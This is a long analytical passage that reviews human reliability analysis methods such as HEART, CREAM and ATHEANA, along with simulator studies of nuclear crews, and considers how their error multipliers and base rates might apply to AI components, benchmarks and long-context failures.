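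For each condition, they looked at where the results clustered and estimated the worst case, using their own judgement to deal with outliers. They kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, revised six and added two:

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | Studies with ratios of 1.02, 1.7 and 2.2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 | Few studies, one with a ratio of 2.2 |
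| Hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | Ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 from a study of cold |
| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep | A considerable body of research |
| Surplus team members | 1.03 | 1.2 | Two older studies and one new one |
| Age | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years from 25 to 85 | About 15 papers |
| Distraction | – | 4 | An earlier review with ratios from 2 to 4 |
| Time of day | – | 2.4 | Laboratory, field and accident studies |

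Bell and Williams kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it, so keeping a condition did not always confirm it. For example, they acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied conflict between immediate and long-term goals, but they kept its multiplier at 2.5.

The evidence for some of the revised values is also thin. The only new study on surplus team members found that learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail their test when another candidate was present, a situation quite different from having an extra operator in a control room. The ratio of 2.2 for stress comes from comparing more anxious people with less anxious ones, so it may reflect lasting differences between the two groups rather than the effect of stress on an individual.

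The multiplier for time of day depends heavily on the reference condition. HEART's multiplier of 2.4 compares the worst hour, around 3 a.m., with the best, around 4 p.m. Laumann and Rasmussen's multiplier of 1.3 for fatigue compares whole night shifts with morning shifts. Both could be right, but an analyst who applied 2.4 to a base rate measured in the morning would probably overstate the effect.

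### Kirwan's test against known error rates

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes a test of HEART that Barry Kirwan published in the 1990s. He chose 30 tasks from a database of human errors. The error rates of all but one came from observations in plants or simulators. He recruited 30 analysts, of whom ten used HEART, ten used THERP, and ten used JHEDI, a quick method from the British nuclear industry. The analysts had two days to estimate the error rates without knowing the recorded values.

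Twenty-three of the 30 analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates. On average, 72% of estimates were within a factor of ten, with individual analysts ranging from 60% to 87%. Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues report that the best result with HEART was 23 out of 30 tasks (76.67%). No method clearly outperformed the others.

If the true rate is 0.01, any estimate between 0.001 and 0.1 is within a factor of ten. That may be accurate enough to decide which tasks deserve attention, but it is too coarse to show whether a condition doubles or triples a failure rate. The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were as likely to be underconfident as overconfident.

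Kirwan's results support HEART's final estimates more than its multipliers. Because the nominal rates differ so widely, an analyst who picked sensible task types could get a good correlation even if the multipliers were wrong. Testing the multipliers would require comparing error rates on the same task under two conditions. The tasks were also mostly maintenance work that relies on skill or rules, so the results provide little evidence of HEART's accuracy for diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

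Some evidence comes from outside the nuclear industry. Boring and colleagues also describe a study in which Maguire used HEART to estimate aircrew error rates for landing, hovering and transit. His estimates were within a factor of ten of rates based on US Army records, which he had adjusted because crews under-report errors that cause no incident.

### One multiplier for every task

Bell and Williams argue that analysts can confidently apply the multipliers to many situations, because each draws on a wide range of studies and is not specific to a task, context or person. This generality is the feature of HEART that matters most for AI. If researchers could pool experiments on long documents into one multiplier, an engineer could measure a component's failure rate on short documents and use the multiplier to estimate its rate on long ones, without testing it on them.

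However, pooling studies produces a single multiplier even if the effect varies between tasks. One of the studies behind the new multiplier for inconsistent displays concluded that consistency may matter most on difficult tasks with a heavy mental load. If so, the right multiplier depends on the task. HEART can allow for this because its multipliers are maxima, and the analyst can choose a lower proportion where a condition matters less. The proportion then reflects both how bad the condition is and how sensitive the task is to it. A proportion of 0.3 for time shortage could mean a mild shortage, or a severe one on a task that haste barely affects.

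Multipliers have also changed when researchers adapted HEART to a single industry. NARA (Nuclear Action Reliability Assessment), which Kirwan and others developed for nuclear plants, uses the same formula with different task types and data. According to Chandler and colleagues, it keeps the multiplier for time pressure at 11 and raises the one for unfamiliarity only from 17 to 20. But inexperience rises from 3 to 8, having to unlearn a technique from 6 to 24, and a poor environment from 1.15 to 8. Some of the difference may come from judgement or new definitions, but Chandler and colleagues still advise NASA to recalibrate the multipliers before using them for space missions.

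HEART's proportion combines the severity of a condition with the task's sensitivity to it, but AI researchers can separate the two. They can measure the severity of many conditions directly, such as the number of tokens in a document, and estimate a task's sensitivity by running the same component repeatedly at each level of severity. They should also publish the spread of results alongside any pooled multiplier. A pooled value of 2.5 for long documents would help an engineer with an untested component if the odds of failure rose by a factor of 2 to 3 in every experiment, but not if the factor ranged from 1 to 30.

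## CREAM: performance conditions and modes of control

In the basic version of CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, the analyst rates nine conditions and counts how many help the operator and how many hinder. The analyst uses the two counts to estimate how much control the operator has over the situation, and each degree of control has its own range of failure probabilities. SPAR-H and HEART instead give each condition its own multiplier. An extended version of CREAM also uses base rates and multipliers, for analysts who need a single figure.

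Hollnagel assumes that errors follow from the context of the work rather than occurring at random. Larouzee, Martin and Calmon (2023), in *Human reliability assessment method applied to investigate human factors in NDT*, turned to CREAM after a case that fits this view. Contractors at a French nuclear plant radiographed a weld three times, and five qualified people interpreted the films six times in all without reporting a crack. After the weld leaked in 2016, a re-examination of the films revealed a 70 mm line. Radiographs from the weld's manufacture could have guided the interpreters, but none of the contractors had asked for them.

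### Counting the conditions

The analyst picks a level for each of the nine common performance conditions:

| Condition | Improves reliability | No significant effect | Reduces reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient or deficient |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Interface and support | Supportive | Adequate or tolerable | Inappropriate |
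| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
| Simultaneous goals | – | Within capacity | More than capacity |
| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | – | Day | Night |
| Training and experience | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration | Very efficient | Efficient or inefficient | Deficient |

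Before counting, the analyst adjusts four of the ratings, because Hollnagel expected some conditions to influence others. *Human reliability analysis of high-temperature molten metal operation based on fuzzy CREAM* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the rules. Crew collaboration counts as reducing reliability if organisation and training both do. The number of goals counts as reducing it if any two of working conditions, interface and procedures do. Working conditions and available time each count as reducing it if four out of five related conditions do. The same rules apply to improvements. These rules add a further penalty when related conditions are bad, whereas SPAR-H's guidance is to avoid penalising one cause twice.

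The analyst then looks up the two totals on a chart divided into four control modes. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, describe the modes as follows:

| Control mode | How the operator chooses the next action | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Haphazardly, with no chance to think | 0.1 to 1 |
| Opportunistic | From habit or superficial features, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
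| Tactical | By following a procedure, with some improvised departures | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

For example, an operator has tactical control when five conditions improve reliability and four reduce it, but opportunistic control when three improve it and five reduce it. One more reducing condition may leave the mode and its failure probability interval unchanged, or it may move the operator into a worse mode and raise both ends of the interval.

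This calculation doesn't depend on the task, so, as Bedford and Bayley point out, any two tasks performed under the same conditions get the same interval. A simple valve closure and a difficult diagnosis would both get 0.001 to 0.1 under tactical control, although SPAR-H's base rates for them differ by a factor of ten. The conditions therefore determine the failure probability instead of multiplying a base rate for the task.

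### Thirteen ways to fail

In the extended version, the analyst splits the task into steps and decides which mental function each step mainly needs: observation, interpretation, planning or execution. The analyst then picks the most likely failure for the step from a list of 13. Chandler and colleagues give these nominal error rates:

| Function | Failure types and nominal rates |
|---|---|
| Observation | Wrong object 0.001; wrong identification 0.003; observation not made 0.003 |
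| Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis 0.2; decision error 0.01; delayed interpretation 0.01 |
| Planning | Priority error 0.01; inadequate plan 0.01 |
| Execution | Wrong type of action 0.003; wrong time 0.003; wrong object 0.0005; wrong sequence 0.003; missed action 0.03 |

Published versions of this list differ. Larouzee and colleagues give 0.02 for a faulty diagnosis and 0.003 for a missed action, each a tenth of the value above. An analyst who copies the wrong values carries the error into every result that uses them.

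The analyst multiplies the nominal rate by a weight for each of the nine conditions. Unlike a SPAR-H multiplier for complexity or stress, a CREAM weight usually depends on the mental function involved. These are the weights when each condition is at its worst:

| Condition at its worst | Observation | Interpretation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Working conditions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
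| Interface and support | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Procedures and plans | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Simultaneous goals | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Available time | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time of day | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Training and experience | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Crew collaboration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All nine together | 960 | 240 | 3,000 | 4,800 |

Chandler and colleagues list execution weights of 2 for interface and 1 for procedures. With those weights, the total would be 960, but Bedford and Bayley calculated 4,800, which requires weights of 5 and 2.

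In CREAM, a bad interface multiplies the probability of observation failures by five but does not change that of planning failures. HEART leaves such differences to the analyst, who chooses what proportion of each condition's effect to apply. For AI components, the equivalent would be to estimate each condition's effect separately for different functions, such as finding a passage in a document and reasoning about it.

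### A train crash worked both ways

In *A posteriori human reliability analysis of a train crash scenario*, Marseguerra, Zio and Librizzi apply the basic version of CREAM to a crash in which a commuter train ran into a stationary one at about 30 km/h. The moving train had a system that sounds an alarm when a driver passes a stop signal, and brakes the train unless the driver acknowledges the alarm. Investigators believe the driver turned the alarm off by reflex and carried on, but they could not confirm this because the driver died in the collision.

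Marseguerra and colleagues rate six conditions as reducing reliability. The station lay beyond a blind downhill curve in rush-hour traffic (working conditions), and the train was running late (available time). The driver habitually reset the alarm, which they count against training, procedures and the interface, and also against the organisation because management had not corrected the misuse. They rate the other three conditions as neutral. Six reducing conditions and no improving ones correspond to scrambled control, which has a failure probability between 0.1 and 1.

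The adjustment rules would raise the count to eight by adding simultaneous goals and crew collaboration. The mode would still be scrambled control, but adding crew collaboration makes little sense because Marseguerra and colleagues considered it irrelevant to this accident. Scrambled control, which is haphazard, also poorly describes what the driver apparently did, since resetting an alarm out of habit is more like opportunistic control.

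The extended version requires a decision about which failure occurred. The investigators' account is compatible with at least four:

| Possible failure | Nominal rate | Combined weight | Product | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the stop signal | 0.003 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Decided wrongly to continue | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reset the alarm when he should have braked | 0.003 | 400 | 1.2 | 1 |
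| Omitted to brake | 0.03 | 400 | 12 | 1 |

All four results lie within the basic version's interval. Two of them reach a failure probability of 1, which is hard to believe of a driver who habitually reset the alarm and had presumably done so many times without a collision. Much of the excess comes from double counting. The habit is counted under organisation, interface, procedures and training, which together contribute a factor of 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 to the execution weight of 400.

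Bedford and Bayley point out that the analyst has to pick the most likely failure before applying the weights, even though the weights can change which failure is most likely. In the table, for example, a decision error starts out more than three times as probable as the wrong type of action but is half as probable after weighting.

Results are less extreme in milder conditions. *A French experiment about CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016), from the French nuclear safety institute IRSN, describes an invented hydrogen leak that operators must stop within 20 minutes. The base chance of a missed action is 0.03. Stressful working conditions and too many goals each double it, and good procedures multiply it by 0.8. This gives 0.03 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.096, which the paper reports as 0.09.

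Fauchille and Roisin had more trouble with the ratings than with the arithmetic. Alarms often ring in a control room, and CREAM gives no volume or frequency at which the noise becomes "incompatible" with the work. Colleagues also disagreed about whether to rate alarm procedures "appropriate" or "acceptable", a choice that would change the estimate for the leak from 0.096 to 0.12. IRSN wrote its own guide with default ratings and required analysts to justify departing from them. A team rating the conditions around an AI agent would face the same problem with a label such as "adequate tools", unless it tied each level to something it could measure.

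### How far the two versions disagree

Bedford and Bayley tested CREAM on every possible set of ratings. Multiplying the number of levels for each performance condition gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 31,104 combinations. Of these, 52% give tactical control, 37% opportunistic, about 7% scrambled and 4% strategic. Strategic control takes up 17% of the chart's area, which makes it look much easier to achieve than it is.

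For each combination, they also calculated all 13 failure probabilities with the extended version. Nearly 10% of the results exceeded 1 and had to be capped there. That share may be too high, because their figures imply a nominal rate of 0.07 for some observation failures, while Chandler and colleagues list 0.003.

If the basic version were a rough summary of the extended one, its interval should contain all 13 of the extended version's probabilities. It did so in fewer than 1% of combinations, and on average it contained about 70% of the probabilities. Under tactical control, for instance, the basic interval runs from 0.001 to 0.1, but the middle 90% of the extended results ran from 0.00064 to 0.48.

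The intervals are too narrow to contain all the failure probabilities. In Bedford and Bayley's figures, the most likely observation failure is 70 times as probable as the least likely, and the weights preserve this ratio because they scale both equally. The scrambled interval covers a factor of 10 and the opportunistic interval a factor of 50. The exceptions occur when capping the probabilities at 1 narrows their range, as in the train crash, where all 13 lie between 0.2 and 1, seven of them because of the cap.

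The test treats every combination of conditions as equally common, which is not true of any workplace. In about 30 hydrogen-leak analyses at IRSN, only four of the nine conditions varied. The percentages therefore describe the method's structure and cannot predict how often a real analyst would get conflicting answers. The mismatch in widths is more serious because it does not depend on which combinations are common. Bedford and Bayley conclude that the two versions are better treated as separate methods.

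Attempts to get a more precise figure from the counts have led back to multipliers. Xi, Yang and colleagues, in *A new hybrid approach to human error probability quantification*, use a single curve in place of the four intervals:

HEP = 0.00381 × exp(−0.619x)

Here x is the number of improving conditions minus the number of reducing ones. Each additional reducing condition multiplies the HEP by exp(0.619), or 1.86, whichever condition it is. The HEP ranges from 1, when all nine conditions are reducing, to 0.00005 at the other extreme. Bedford and Bayley give the lower limit as 0.000005, with a misplaced zero. That error would lower the HEP under neutral conditions almost fourfold, from 0.0038 to 0.0010.

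Bedford and Bayley's own replacement also uses the net count, with a separate curve for each mental function. Its intervals are typically less than half as wide as the basic version's. When conditions are close to neutral, each additional bad condition multiplies the failure probability by roughly 1.6 to 1.9. This is similar to Xi and colleagues' figure, but the agreement is little evidence about real operators because both calculations start from Hollnagel's numbers.

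Those numbers have weak support. Chandler and colleagues trace them to expert judgement and four earlier methods, including HEART and THERP, and know of no empirical validation of CREAM's results. Larouzee and colleagues, however, report that independent studies have validated the model of control behind the four modes. Both can be true, since people may well behave in these four ways even if the probabilities are wrong. On his web page *CREAM*, Hollnagel has called the method obsolete since 2012, partly because it examines the human separately from the rest of the system.

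### Control modes for an AI agent

A multiplier suits a component that makes the same kinds of mistake more or less often, whereas a control mode represents a change in how the operator acts. The counterpart for an AI agent would be a regime, a pattern of behaviour that lasts for many steps and has its own failure rate. An agent that keeps repeating a failed command, or keeps working after losing track of its goal, would be in a different regime from one that occasionally misreads a file name.

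Ezell and colleagues' example of a customer-support agent that loses access to the order history comes close to this, because the agent stops using orders altogether rather than becoming slightly worse at reading them. A single example without failure rates cannot show how common such regimes are.

An average failure rate can hide whether failures are concentrated in some runs or spread across all of them. Suppose an agent fails 2% of its tasks in normal runs and 90% in runs where it gets stuck in a loop. If some condition raises the share of looping runs from 1% to 10%, the overall failure rate rises from 2.88% to 10.8%. A multiplier of 3.75 describes this increase, but it would also describe an agent that never loops and whose failure rate rises from 2.88% to 10.8% in every run.

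The agent that sometimes loops is more likely to cause an accident that requires two failures in the same run. Its chance of failing two given tasks is 8.1%, because a looping run usually fails both. The agent that never loops makes independent errors, so its chance is 0.108 × 0.108, or about 1.2%. Software that stops a run after several identical actions could help the looping agent but would not help the other.

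A failure rate that rises smoothly as a condition gets worse can still be the result of distinct regimes. Each run might switch abruptly but at a different point, so the average over many runs would be a smooth curve. CREAM's intervals for its control modes also overlap, so a failure rate of 0.05 is consistent with both tactical and opportunistic control. Detecting a regime requires records of what the agent did in individual runs.

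CREAM analysts infer the control mode from the conditions, which in the train crash gave a label that did not match the driver's behaviour. Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson instead used observation and questionnaires to describe a human team's behaviour in each time interval in terms of the four control modes. Researchers could label an agent's logs in a similar way, but they would need different categories, such as repeated identical actions or actions unrelated to the instructions. They could then measure separately how a condition changes the share of runs in each category and how it changes the failure rate within a category.

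## Does a task have an error rate apart from its context?

SPAR-H, HEART and the extended version of CREAM all start from a nominal error rate, as if a task had its own chance of failure apart from its circumstances. Critics within human reliability analysis have long doubted that such a rate exists. If they are right, analysts who multiply it by a factor for time pressure are adjusting a number that doesn't correspond to anything real, and so would engineers who apply the procedure to AI.

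### Methods built on context

Dougherty (1993), who had already called for a second generation of methods, wrote in *Context and human reliability analysis* that "context is everything". Nuclear analysts at the time mostly used two methods. In the first, THERP, they broke a task into steps, but Dougherty could find no rule for when to stop, and so no basic unit of behaviour with its own error rate. In the second, they read the failure probability off a curve that falls as the available time grows. With plenty of time, the curve gives probabilities so low that one analyst replaced them with a minimum of 0.00001. Some versions also start the clock when an alarm sounds, although trained operators may have expected that alarm for some time.

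Dougherty's main example comes from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States. During an emergency, a written procedure called for a step that no plant had ever carried out. The operators held off because they expected another plan to solve the problem, and it did, though later than the procedure allowed. The owner later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had done, and the regulator shut the plant down for 14 months over the violation. Dougherty considered the operators' choice both the best one available and an unsafe act. An analyst could record it as an error or a success, depending on whether they were counting departures from procedure or outcomes.

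Dougherty conceded that the contextual approach had no way yet to produce the numbers that risk assessment requires. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sponsored an attempt to supply one, called ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). The version that the NRC (2000) published gives analysts a structured way to search for "error-forcing contexts". These are combinations of plant conditions and PSFs that make an error likely, whatever the usual error rate for the task. The analyst estimates how often each context occurs and how likely people are to fail in it, then adds up the products:

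P(failure) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(failure in that context)

Suppose a valve indicator sticks once in 1,000 uses and misleads operators, who then fail 90% of the time. With a working indicator, they fail once in 10,000 uses. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.001, and nine-tenths of it comes from the stuck indicator. Doubling the ordinary error rate would raise the overall rate by 10%, but doubling the frequency of stuck indicators would raise it by 90%. An analyst would therefore learn more by studying the indicator than by refining the ordinary error rate.

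An advisory committee of the NRC objected in 1999 that the ATHEANA report used the term "error-forcing context" inconsistently. In places, the report allowed an error-forcing context to be so weak that the unsafe act was no more likely than usual. Under that usage, any context qualifies. The sum over contexts still works, because it needs only a frequency and a failure probability for each one, but the analyst can no longer use the term to identify which contexts deserve attention.

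### Error as a judgement made afterwards

Hollnagel goes further and objects to the concept of error itself. Moura, Beer and colleagues, in *Human error analysis*, group CREAM with ATHEANA as methods that put context first and play down a "hypothetical inherent human error probability". In *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001), Hollnagel and Amalberti advised people to stop using the term "human error" and to study how performance varies and how people control it. In his 2012 note on CREAM, Hollnagel rejected the idea that mental processes have a reliability and attributed that idea to the mindset of risk assessment. He called "error" theoretically vacuous and wrote that, in hindsight, only the words "analysis" and "method" in CREAM's name made sense.

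A wartime example shows why an error rate is hard to assign to a person. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated crash landings of the B-17 bomber. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, and busy pilots sometimes retracted the wheels by mistake. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. After this and related work on cockpit design, such errors virtually disappeared. The earlier error rate would have been a poor guide to how the same pilots performed in a different cockpit.

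Read and colleagues also argue that calling an action an error requires judging what the correct action was. They trace a shift from what the safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the old view, in which human error causes accidents, to a new view, in which it is a symptom of problems in the wider system. Hollnagel's Safety-II similarly focuses on everyday work, in which people constantly adjust to circumstances and things usually go right. On this account, the same variability produces both successes and failures, and investigators call an action an error once they know the outcome. The label matters because people cite figures such as the 94% of US road crashes assigned to drivers as a reason to automate.

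Leveson (2020) disputes this history in *Safety III*. She argues that Safety-I, Hollnagel's name for the older approach, bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. But she also proposes a systems approach of her own, so her objection does not support the idea of a context-free error rate.

The argument about hindsight is persuasive for accident investigations but weaker for predictions. An analyst can define failure before anyone acts, for example as not closing a valve within five minutes. The analyst still has to choose the time limit, but that choice doesn't depend on how events turn out.

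### Why risk analysts keep the numbers

A fault tree needs a probability for every event. Leaving the operator out of the alarm-filter example would still imply an estimate, because the calculation would then treat the operator as either perfect or useless. ATHEANA puts context first, but its sum also requires failure probabilities.

Rough numbers can also be useful. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, are severe critics who regard errors as socially defined events and warn that people trust the models too much. But they distinguish estimates of a system's total failure probability from rough rankings of where people might fail, which help designers improve the system, and they suspect that the rankings do more good. If every human error probability (HEP) is too low by a factor of five, the ranking stays the same. It becomes unreliable when some estimates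 are much further off than others.

Defenders can also point out that anyone can check whether a numerical prediction is wrong. Kirwan's test of HEART compared estimates with recorded error rates, but most of the tasks were maintenance work. A larger project tested predictions for control-room crews during simulated accidents.

### Fourteen crews in a simulator

The NRC's 2014 report *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes experiments at a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews each faced four accidents they had not been told about. Thirteen teams of analysts used human reliability methods to predict which tasks the crews would fail, and how often. The staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before they saw the results.

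The accidents came in pairs, one standard and one with extra malfunctions. In one pair, a tube broke inside a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to make steam. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to cool the reactor directly by a procedure called "bleed and feed". *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) gives these failure counts:

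| Task | Failures in easier conditions | Failures in harder conditions | Main added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the broken steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | Steam line break; radiation readings fail |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 | Same accident |
| Reduce the reactor's pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 | Same accident, with a pump fault |
| Close off a relief valve stuck partly open | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Display shows the valve as closed |
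| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two of three level gauges stick |

An error rate for finding the broken steam generator would be uninformative without the conditions. Crews failed at this task about 7% of the time in the easier version of the accident and 50% of the time in the harder one. The NRC's summary reports that no crew failed in the easier version, rather than one, but that difference does not change the pattern.

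The harder accident also affected some tasks much more than others. By the 2016 counts, it multiplied the odds of failing to find the broken steam generator by 13, because crews lacked the radiation readings that would have helped them find it. It had little visible effect on the task of cooling the reactor, so a single multiplier for "complex accident" would fit one of these tasks badly. The stuck relief valve comes closest to ATHEANA's error-forcing context, since every crew with the misleading display failed and every crew with the correct one succeeded.

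These counts are small. With no failures among 14 crews, the 90% interval for the failure probability runs from 0.0001 to 0.13. The harder accidents also contained more difficulties than most risk models include, and the researchers often set stricter deadlines. The counts are therefore more useful as evidence that conditions matter than as estimates of how often real crews fail.

The bleed-and-feed results also support the point about judgement. The written rule was to start bleed-and-feed when the water level fell below 12% in two steam generators, but the stuck gauges never showed this. Three crews still started in time, two of them because they had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which is another trigger for starting. If the researchers had defined success as restoring the flow of water to the steam generators, those two crews would have failed.

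### How the predictions compared

Analysts disagreed widely about the same tasks. Even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest estimates, the others differed by a factor of up to 100 for the broken tube and roughly 10 for the lost water supply. The teams made the second set of predictions after seeing the results of the first, so the smaller spread may reflect what they had learned. No method gave consistently high or low estimates, so it is hard to correct the estimates with a simple adjustment.

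Taken together, the estimates correctly ranked the four hardest tasks in the broken-tube accidents, but many were too low for the hardest one. One team using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would fail to close off the relief valve with the misleading display, but all seven crews failed to do it. The team had left diagnosis out of its analysis because it assumed that crews would understand the situation once they were following the right procedure.

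Analysts erred in the opposite direction on recovery. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late managed it within another 25 minutes. Most analyst teams had predicted many more failures, because they followed THERP in assuming that one failure makes the next more likely. They gave too little weight to the new information crews received as the accident developed, such as gauge readings that became obviously wrong.

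Crews also differed in how they communicated and divided the work, whereas most of the methods assume a typical crew. Xiao and Tong similarly criticize methods that give one operator one error probability. They cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where the crew continued to misunderstand the state of the plant for nearly 138 minutes.

The Halden study used so many methods that its researchers could not easily separate a method's effect from that of the people using it. Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, therefore had nine teams apply four methods, with two or three teams per method. This time the analysts could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their estimates varied less than at Halden and mostly rose with task difficulty. The estimates still differed by a factor of 10 to 30 for most tasks, and by a factor of about 1,000 for the easiest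 task because of two outliers.

Some of the agreement was also misleading, because teams using the same method sometimes reached similar totals for different reasons, with one attributing most of the risk to diagnosis and another to carrying out the action. A plant that acted on the wrong explanation might improve its controls when its operators needed clearer information. SPAR-H gave less consistent numbers than ASEP, although two teams per method are too few to show which is more reliable.

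The two studies support rough rankings more than precise probabilities. They also support the critics on the most important point, because analysts were most often too optimistic about tasks where misleading information or competing demands made failure likely.

### A base rate for an AI component

An engineer can measure an AI component's failure rate under fixed conditions far more precisely than the Halden researchers could measure a crew's, because the engineer can clear the model's memory between runs, while a crew remembers an accident it has already faced. If 200 of 10,000 independent runs fail, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. Very low rates take many more runs to establish. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million at 95% confidence, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure.

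Rerunning the same tasks also has limits. Suppose a model reads insurance files and always fails on one of 20 test files but never on the others. A million reruns would confirm a 5% failure rate on those 20 files, but another 20 might include no file that it fails on, or three. To estimate the failure rate on insurance files in general, the engineer needs more files as well as more runs.

Benchmarks add a further complication, because they average over a mix of tasks that someone chose. Suppose two models extract the amount claimed from insurance files, and two benchmarks contain the same three kinds of file in different proportions. All figures are invented:

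| Kind of file | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate | Share in office benchmark | Share in archive benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed forms | 1% | 2% | 80% | 30% |
| Letters | 4% | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Handwritten notes | 20% | 10% | 5% | 40% |

Model A's average failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.4% on the office benchmark and 9.5% on the archive benchmark. The second rate is about four times the first, although the model is the same. Model B's averages are 2.7% and 5.8%, so Model A looks better on the office benchmark and worse on the archive benchmark. Even a rough ranking of the models can therefore depend on the task mix.

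Using either average as a nominal error rate can count the effect of handwriting twice, because both averages already include handwritten notes. Model A fails 20 times as often on handwritten notes as on typed forms, so the multiplier of 20 is valid only when applied to the rate for typed forms. The true failure rate on handwritten notes is 20%, but multiplying the office average by 20 gives 48%, and multiplying the archive average by 20 gives an impossible 190%.

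Even with a single kind of file, the engineer has to choose a reference condition. Nuclear plants have licensed crews and approved procedures, so analysts have some idea of which conditions are ordinary. A language model has no such standard setup, because its prompt, tools, reasoning budget and context length all vary, and a vendor may change the default settings in the next release. The engineer could measure the base rate under the best conditions, as HEART's premise requires, or under typical ones, as in SPAR-H.

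Either of two conditions can serve as the reference for a base rate. If a model fails on 2% of short files and 6% of long ones, an engineer can start at 2% and multiply by 3 for long files, or start at 6% and divide by 3 for short ones. Mistakes arise when someone combines a base rate from one reference condition with multipliers from another. The most common setup in the planned use is a sensible default reference, because the engineer can then measure the failure rate directly for most runs and needs multipliers only for the rest.

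Developers could make their results easier to reuse by publishing a failure rate for each kind of task alongside the average. An insurer could then weight the rates by how often each kind of task occurs in its own files (its operational profile). That calculation would still be wrong if the insurer's handwritten notes were much harder to read than those in the benchmark.

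## Context length and the position of information

An insurer's model may read a two-page claim one day and a 400-page file the next. Context length, the amount of text the model works from at once, is a natural candidate for a performance-shaping factor because it is easy to count in tokens. But longer files usually differ in other ways. If the model has to extract the amount claimed, extra pages may move that amount from the start of the file to the middle and may mention other sums, such as an earlier estimate. An analyst who compares short files with long ones therefore measures the combined effect of length, the position of the needed fact, and similar text around it.

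### Why extra text can cause errors

Most language models use a mechanism called attention. Before a model produces each token, it gives every earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, gives the formula:

share of the needed fact = exp(s) / (exp(s) + sum of exp(r) over all other tokens)

Here s is the score of the needed fact and r is the score of each other token. With invented scores, in which neutral tokens score 0, the shares are:

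| Text around the fact | Share if the fact scores 10 | Share if the fact scores 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 neutral tokens | 96% | 52% |
| 30,000 neutral tokens | 42% | 4% |
| 1,000 neutral tokens and one rival that scores 10 | 49% | 5% |

One rival takes as much attention as about 22,000 neutral tokens. Extra length also does more harm when the needed fact has a low score, for instance because it shares no words with the question. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because a real model runs many of these calculations in parallel. Liu measured attention shares in five small models over 126,473 trials. The shares explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the probability of the right answer fell, while length explained at most 8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not alter the shares to test their effect.

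The effect of position has a different cause, probably training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) proposes that models get too little training on examples where important information is in the middle of a long text. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on questions about short segments within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and report that this largely overcame the loss of information in the middle.

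### Where the fact sits

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made the position effect widely known. According to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the 2023 study moved the document containing an answer to different places among other documents, and also asked models to look up one value in a long list of labelled values. Accuracy was worst when the information was in the middle, and no model did equally well at every position.

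The pattern persists in some newer models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a restricted set of outputs, on texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle.

However, the size and even the shape of the effect vary. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that some models favour the start of a text and others the end, and that the bias changes with length and task. The bias can become marginal when software retrieves passages and pastes them into the prompt, because position then affects the distracting passages as well as the useful ones. A multiplier for "fact in the middle" would need a separate value for each of these cases.

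### Facts that share no words with the question

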